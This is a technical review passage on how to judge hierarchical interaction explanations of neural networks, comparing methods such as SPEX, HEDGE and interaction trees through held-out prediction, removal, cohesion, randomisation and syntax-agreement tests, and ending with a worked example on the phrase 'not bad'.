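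During training, the predictions first matched versions of belief propagation that used only short-range relations, then versions that included more of the tree. In networks trained on masked symbols, early layers exchanged information mainly within small blocks and later layers within larger ones. Probes on each layer accurately identified ancestors up to the corresponding level of the tree, but were less accurate for higher ancestors. Training on filtered data removed the attention patterns for the missing levels, which is stronger evidence that those patterns reflect the planted hierarchy than results from a single trained network would be.

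Garnier-Brun and colleagues gave the transformers as many layers as the tree had levels. They also constructed a transformer of the same depth to prove that such a network can carry out belief propagation, but they do not describe it as an exact account of what the trained networks compute.

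## Judging a hierarchy when the true structure is unknown

For a network trained on real reviews or photographs, no formula or grammar gives the correct hierarchy. An analyst still has reason to suspect that a proposed hierarchy is wrong if it predicts the network's outputs badly, changes with every new sample of masks, or looks the same for a network that has learned nothing.

These checks can disagree, and the right ones depend on what the explanation is for. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that "faithfulness" is an incompletely specified relation between a model and an explanation. It discusses adverse action notices, which tell people why a lender refused them credit. A Shapley ranking is supported if the aim is to divide joint effects among the features, but there can be reason to reject it if the aim is to show applicants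 their most consequential deficiencies.

### Predicting outputs for unseen masks

A list of interactions should predict the network's output for masks not used in the fitting. Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 10,000 new random masks per input. On reviews of 256 to 511 words, SPEX had an R² of 0.76 and SHAP had an R² of −6.77. A negative R² means the predictions are worse than always guessing the average output. Shapley values only have to add up to the output for the complete input, so they can be correct and still predict masked inputs badly.

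This check can show that single-feature scores are not enough. In Kang and colleagues' tests on HotpotQA questions with 8 to 15 sentences, the best formula with one score per sentence reached 0.38. Faith-Banzhaf, a relative of Faith-Shap that weights all masks equally, reached 0.63 with pairs, 0.77 with triples and 0.84 with groups of four. SPEX reached 0.87.

Butler and colleagues note that a high R² over all masks also limits the errors in the Fourier coefficients, because the squared errors in the coefficients add up to the mean squared error of the predictions. If R² is 0.76, no missing coefficient can account for more than 24% of the variation.

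However, randomly masked inputs rarely resemble the original. Only 211 of the 1,048,576 possible masks for a 20-word sentence keep at least 18 words, so a random sample of 10,000 contains about two of them. A list can score well on such a sample and still be wrong about the effect of deleting one word. Reporting R² separately for lightly masked inputs would reveal such errors.

### Removing the top groups

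*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two removal tests. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the prediction when the top features are removed, and sufficiency is the fall when only those features remain. A good explanation should produce a large fall in the first test and a small one in the second.

A correct group can fail either the comprehensiveness test or the sufficiency test. In f = (x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND x4), with all inputs at 1, the group {1,2} fails comprehensiveness because the other pair keeps the output on when {1,2} is removed. It passes sufficiency because the output also stays on when only {1,2} is kept. In g = (x1 OR x2) AND (x3 OR x4), with the same inputs, removing {1,2} turns the output off, so the group passes comprehensiveness. Keeping only {1,2} also turns the output off, so it fails sufficiency.

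Chen and colleagues also ran their deletion test of HEDGE on 2,000 long film reviews. Removing the top 20% of words lowered the probability of the predicted class by these amounts:

| Method | Recurrent network | Convolutional network | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEDGE | 0.783 | 0.719 | 0.411 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.757 | 0.707 | 0.355 |
| LIME | 0.764 | 0.691 | 0.060 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.630 | 0.598 | 0.335 |

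HEDGE also did best when padding replaced the deleted words. Leave-one-out sometimes beat it when fewer words were removed, and Chen and colleagues suspect this is because leave-one-out selects words the same way the test does. As on short reviews, the results support HEDGE's word scores but not its tree.

Kang and colleagues used a removal test that gives methods credit for identifying influential groups of features. Each method chooses the set of features whose joint removal it predicts will change the output most. On inputs with 32 to 63 features, SPEX did about as well on film reviews as methods limited to pairs, and better than all the other methods on DROP and HotpotQA.

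Replacing words with synonyms avoids leaving gaps in the text. AIhub's *identifying interactions at scale for llms* (2026) describes such a test on the altered trolley problem that GPT-4o mini usually got wrong. Replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" had little effect. Replacing all four words in SPEX's top group (both occurrences of "trolley", plus "pulling" and "lever") reduced the failure rate to near zero. This is good evidence that the group matters, but replacing more words could have a larger effect even without an interaction. Replacing only "pulling" and "lever", and then other sets of four words, would make the test more specific.

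### Shuffling a phrase

Chen and colleagues introduced the cohesion score to test whether the words of a phrase work together. They take the phrase out of the sentence and put its words back one at a time in random positions. The score is the average fall in the probability of the predicted class over 100 such shuffles.

Zhang and colleagues used the same score to compare their interaction trees with their own implementation of HEDGE. The table also includes the scores that Chen and colleagues had published for HEDGE on the same dataset of short film reviews:

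| Network | Interaction trees | HEDGE, run by Zhang and colleagues | HEDGE, run by Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.037 | 0.033 | 0.124 |
| ELMo | 0.133 | 0.131 | – |
| Convolutional network | 0.063 | 0.023 | 0.016 |
| Recurrent network | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.020 |
| Transformer | 0.012 | 0.008 | – |

Interaction trees scored higher on every network, but their lead on BERT was only 0.004, much smaller than the 0.091 difference between the two results for HEDGE. Differences in the trained networks, the implementations and the rules for choosing the most important phrase could all contribute to that gap between the HEDGE results. The leads on the convolutional and recurrent networks are more convincing. HEDGE also beat agglomerative contextual decomposition in the original tests on a recurrent network, scoring 0.020 against 0.015 on short reviews and 0.050 against 0.038 on long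 ones.

Cohesion measures sensitivity to word order, which is not the same as interaction. A network that ignores word order could respond strongly to "not" and "good" together, yet their cohesion score would be zero. Long phrases may also score higher because more words move, and those words can land inside other phrases and break them up. A comparison with random phrases of the same length would help, but neither set of published scores includes one.

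### New samples, networks and baselines

Zhang and colleagues measured sampling error by estimating each sentence's Shapley values twice and calculating

2‖φ − φ′‖ / (‖φ‖ + ‖φ′‖),

where φ and φ′ are the lists of scores from the two runs. A small value does not guarantee a stable tree. If two possible joins score 0.31 and 0.29, a small error can reverse their order and change every later join, so the analyst still has to check which groups recur.

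Retraining the network tests whether the hierarchy is a property of the task or only of one trained model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, the same for every model, and complete. The same problem can affect groups of features. If x1 and x2 are always equal in the training data, one network may combine x3 with x1 and another may combine it with x2. Their trees will differ, and both can be correct. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) points out that explanations can also differ between types of model, because a decision tree can have interactions that a linear model cannot represent. Disagreement between accurate models therefore undermines any claim that the hierarchy belongs to the task, but it does not show that the method failed.

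Repeating the analysis with another baseline shows whether a group depends on how the analyst removes features. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) warns that zeros and average values can add artificial signals, such as black or grey dots in an image. It uses a mask token for text and states that this avoids unnatural inputs. This claim is more plausible for BERT, which was trained on inputs containing its mask token, than for a text generator trained without one.

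### Randomising the weights

An explanation of what a network has learned should change if the network's weights are replaced with random ones. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced this test for maps that highlight important pixels. The test randomises all the weights at once, cumulatively from layer to layer, or in only one layer at a time.

Methods that remove features usually pass the randomisation test. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) found this for single-feature scores on tabular and image data. It also calculated the original network's scores twice to show how much they varied from sampling alone. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) introduces a hierarchical Shapley method and reports that the method's maps degraded completely when the network was randomised.

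Showing that a hierarchy depends on the network's weights is only weak evidence that the hierarchy is correct. HEDGE's output depends on the weights, but HEDGE still finds the wrong groups in g. When the tree comes from a parser, changing the weights can change only the scores, so the analyst should check the tree and the scores separately.

Failing a randomisation test is not conclusive either. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the weights. It cites a case in which integrated gradients failed when the test ignored the signs of the scores but passed when the test included them. Interaction scores can also be correct and still stay the same after randomisation. The function w1x1 + w2x2 has no interaction whatever its weights are, so a correct method returns zero both times.

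### What a tree adds to a list

Suppose an analyst predicts the output of f from a constant, one term for each feature and one AND term for each group in a tree. With the best possible weights, the results over all 16 masks are:

| Terms | R² |
|---|---|
| Single features only | 0.57 |
| Single features and the tree that joins {1,3} with {2,4} | 0.60 |
| Single features and the tree that joins {1,2} with {3,4} | 1.00 |

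Nearly all of the wrong tree's R² of 0.60 comes from the single features, so it gives little support to the tree's groups. Only one of the 15 binary trees reaches 1.00, so here R² identifies the right groups. For a four-way AND, all 15 trees reach 1.00 because each includes the full set of features, so R² cannot distinguish them. A tree's R² therefore needs to be compared with those of random, left-branching and right-branching trees.

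Even the correct tree predicts no better than a flat list of the same groups, since the terms are identical. The tree adds something only if its arrangement leads to further predictions that succeed. For example, assuming that groups are nested could allow accurate predictions from fewer network runs, as Butler and colleagues found with ProxySPEX. A tree can also imply that the network treats "not bad" as a unit. Replacing that phrase with another that has the same effect should then leave the rest of the tree unchanged, a prediction that doesn't follow from a flat list.

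### Comparing explanations with people's judgements

Chen and colleagues asked nine crowd workers to guess a network's predictions on 100 long film reviews. The workers saw each review and the highest-scoring word or phrase, of at most five words, from each method. They could answer "positive", "negative" or "N/A". For the recurrent network, their guesses matched the prediction 89% of the time with HEDGE, 85% with LIME, 82% with leave-one-out and 68% with agglomerative contextual decomposition.

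The recurrent network classified 87% of the reviews correctly, so a person who judged every review correctly and ignored the explanations would have matched 87% of its predictions. Guesses on the reviews that the network misclassified would be more informative. The workers seem to have used the phrases, because with HEDGE they matched only 75% of BERT's predictions, although BERT was 97% accurate. But they never saw a tree, so the study, like the student study of agglomerative contextual decomposition, is weak evidence that the hierarchy is faithful.

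Kang and colleagues compared SPEX's groups with human labels in HotpotQA, where people had marked the sentences needed to answer each question. To find out on which day a certain magazine appears, for example, a reader must combine a sentence about an actor's award nomination with one about the magazine. For the ten strongest interactions S1 to S10, the measure is

Recovery = (1/10) Σ |S* ∩ Si| / |Si|,

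where S* is the set of labelled sentences. If an interaction contains two labelled sentences and one unlabelled one, it contributes 2/3.

Kang and colleagues compared SPEX with Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf, both limited to groups of up to three sentences because no question needed more. They reported that SPEX led by 8.8, 9.2 and 6.2 percentage points with 1,344, 5,376 and 21,504 network runs, respectively. The scale on their chart goes up to 30%, so most of the sentences in the top groups appear to have been unlabelled. If three of 24 sentences have labels, random groups would score 12.5% on average. The maximum score with groups of up to three would be 90%, because three labelled sentences form only seven groups.

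This measure does not test whether the sentences interact, because three labelled sentences listed separately score as high as groups that combine them. One example gives more direct evidence of interaction. In a text of 128 sentences, SPEX's strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three labelled sentences.

Human labels may also differ from what the model uses. *HotpotQA* (2018) reports that crowd workers agreed less about the supporting sentences than about the answers. *AttriBoT* (2024), which approximates leave-one-out scores with less compute, found that its approximations were closer to the human labels than to the target model's own scores.

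### Agreement with syntax

A tree can describe a network faithfully without resembling a grammatical parse. Zhang and colleagues compared their interaction trees with a parser's trees on the CoLA acceptability task and on short film reviews. The table gives the unlabelled F1, out of 100:

| Source of the tree | CoLA | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 36.1 | 17.7 |
| ELMo | 15.4 | 16.7 |
| Convolutional network | 15.2 | 11.7 |
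| Recurrent network | 12.7 | 29.1 |
| Transformer | 3.5 | 23.5 |
| Random | 15.1 | 16.3 |
| Left-branching | 2.7 | 12.3 |
| Right-branching | 60.5 | 47.4 |

BERT's trees on CoLA were much closer to the parser's than random trees were. But right-branching trees, which ignore the words, were even closer, because English phrases often branch to the right. BERT's score is therefore evidence that its trees overlap somewhat with syntax, but not that BERT parses sentences.

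Zhang and Nie (2020), in *Inducing Grammar from Long Short-Term Memory Networks by Shapley Decomposition*, found even less agreement. They applied agglomerative contextual decomposition to two recurrent networks that rated film reviews. On a different overlap score, the extracted trees scored 29.7 and 30.2 against a parser's trees, while random trees scored 27.6. They then trained new networks to combine words in the order given by the extracted trees. These networks classified 54% to 63% of sentences correctly, compared with 75% to 78% for networks that used grammatical trees. The structure of the extracted trees may not explain the whole gap, since their phrase labels came from contribution scores.

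A mismatch between a hierarchy and syntax has several possible explanations. The method may be inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues' method did almost as well as a binary tree can on planted formulas, but it may do worse on networks, and it cannot join distant words. The network may also ignore syntax, which an analyst can test by rearranging the same words into sentences with different structures and checking whether the output changes.

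The task may also not require syntax. A network can often rate a review from a few phrases, and BERT's trees were closer to the parser's on CoLA than on reviews. But the task cannot explain everything, because the other four networks did little or no better than random on CoLA. Syntax clearly helps in some tasks. *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models* (2025) found that language models trained with real parses predicted text better than models trained with left- or right-branching trees, and did much better on tests of syntax.

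*Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024) measures how strongly two words interact when a language model predicts another word, but does not build trees from these interactions. Position had the largest effect. Interactions weakened as the two words moved apart or away from the predicted word, so Singhvi and colleagues compared only pairs at the same distances. Among these, words closer together in the grammatical tree tended to interact more strongly. All the statistically significant correlations were in this direction, and they were stronger in BERT than in GPT-2.

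Words in the same idiom, such as "break a leg", also interacted more than average. This held at all distances in BERT, but only at longer ones in GPT-2. Pieces of a single word interacted less than other neighbouring tokens in English, German and Turkish. Singhvi and colleagues suggest this is because the model can predict a missing piece from the rest of the word.

They found similar links to known structure in other kinds of data. In a speech model, neighbouring moments of sound interacted more at boundaries between a consonant and a vowel than between two consonants. In image classifiers, pixels on an object's edge interacted less with their neighbours than other pixels did. Among nearby pixels, edge pixels interacted most strongly with those inside the object, but this difference disappeared at longer distances.

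Because these results control for distance, they are better evidence about syntax than a match between whole trees. But the score measures the joint effect of two features only when all the others are present, so it would miss the real groups in f, as leave-one-out scores do. It also has no sign and cannot show how pairs combine into larger phrases.

### A verdict on one tree

In an invented example, a network rates "The service was slow but the food was not bad" as positive, with log-odds of 1.2. The proposed tree has one branch for "the service was slow" and another for "but the food was not bad", which contains "not bad". The analyst fits the interactions on 300 of the 1,024 possible masks and tests them on the rest.

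| Check | Result for "not bad" | Result for the rest of the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen masks | Adding it to the single words raises R² from 0.70 to 0.89 | The other eight groups raise R² to 0.91 |
| Removal | Joint effect of +2.9 | No other pair of words exceeds 0.6 in magnitude |
| Shuffling | Cohesion score of 0.32, against 0.03 for other neighbouring pairs | "The food was not bad" scores 0.34 |
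| 20 new samples of masks | Appears in all 20 trees | "The service was slow" appears in 9 |
| Mask token, deletion, sampled words | +2.9, +2.4, +1.7 | The interaction between "the service" and "was slow" is +0.3, −0.2, +0.1 |
| 20 copies with random weights | First join in 2, about what chance would give | No group recurs more often than chance |
| Other trees | Right-branching trees also contain it and reach an R² of 0.90 | Left-branching trees reach 0.71 and random trees average 0.74 |

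The joint effect is calculated from four log-odds: 1.2 with both words, −1.8 without "not", 0.3 without "bad" and 0.2 without either. It equals 1.2 + 1.8 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 2.9. Removing the whole phrase lowers the log-odds by only 1.0, while removing "not" alone lowers them by 3.0, so a test that simply removed the phrase would have underrated it.

Every check supports the group "not bad", but the larger groups add little to the predictions and often disappear when the analysis is repeated. The right-branching tree, which has no group for "the service was slow", predicts almost as well. The analyst therefore can't conclude that the network processes the sentence as two clauses joined by "but". They can conclude at most that, in this sentence, "not" and "bad" together raise the log-odds of a positive rating by 1.7 to 2.9 (depending on the baseline) more than the sum of their separate effects,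 and that the rating depends on the two words' positions.
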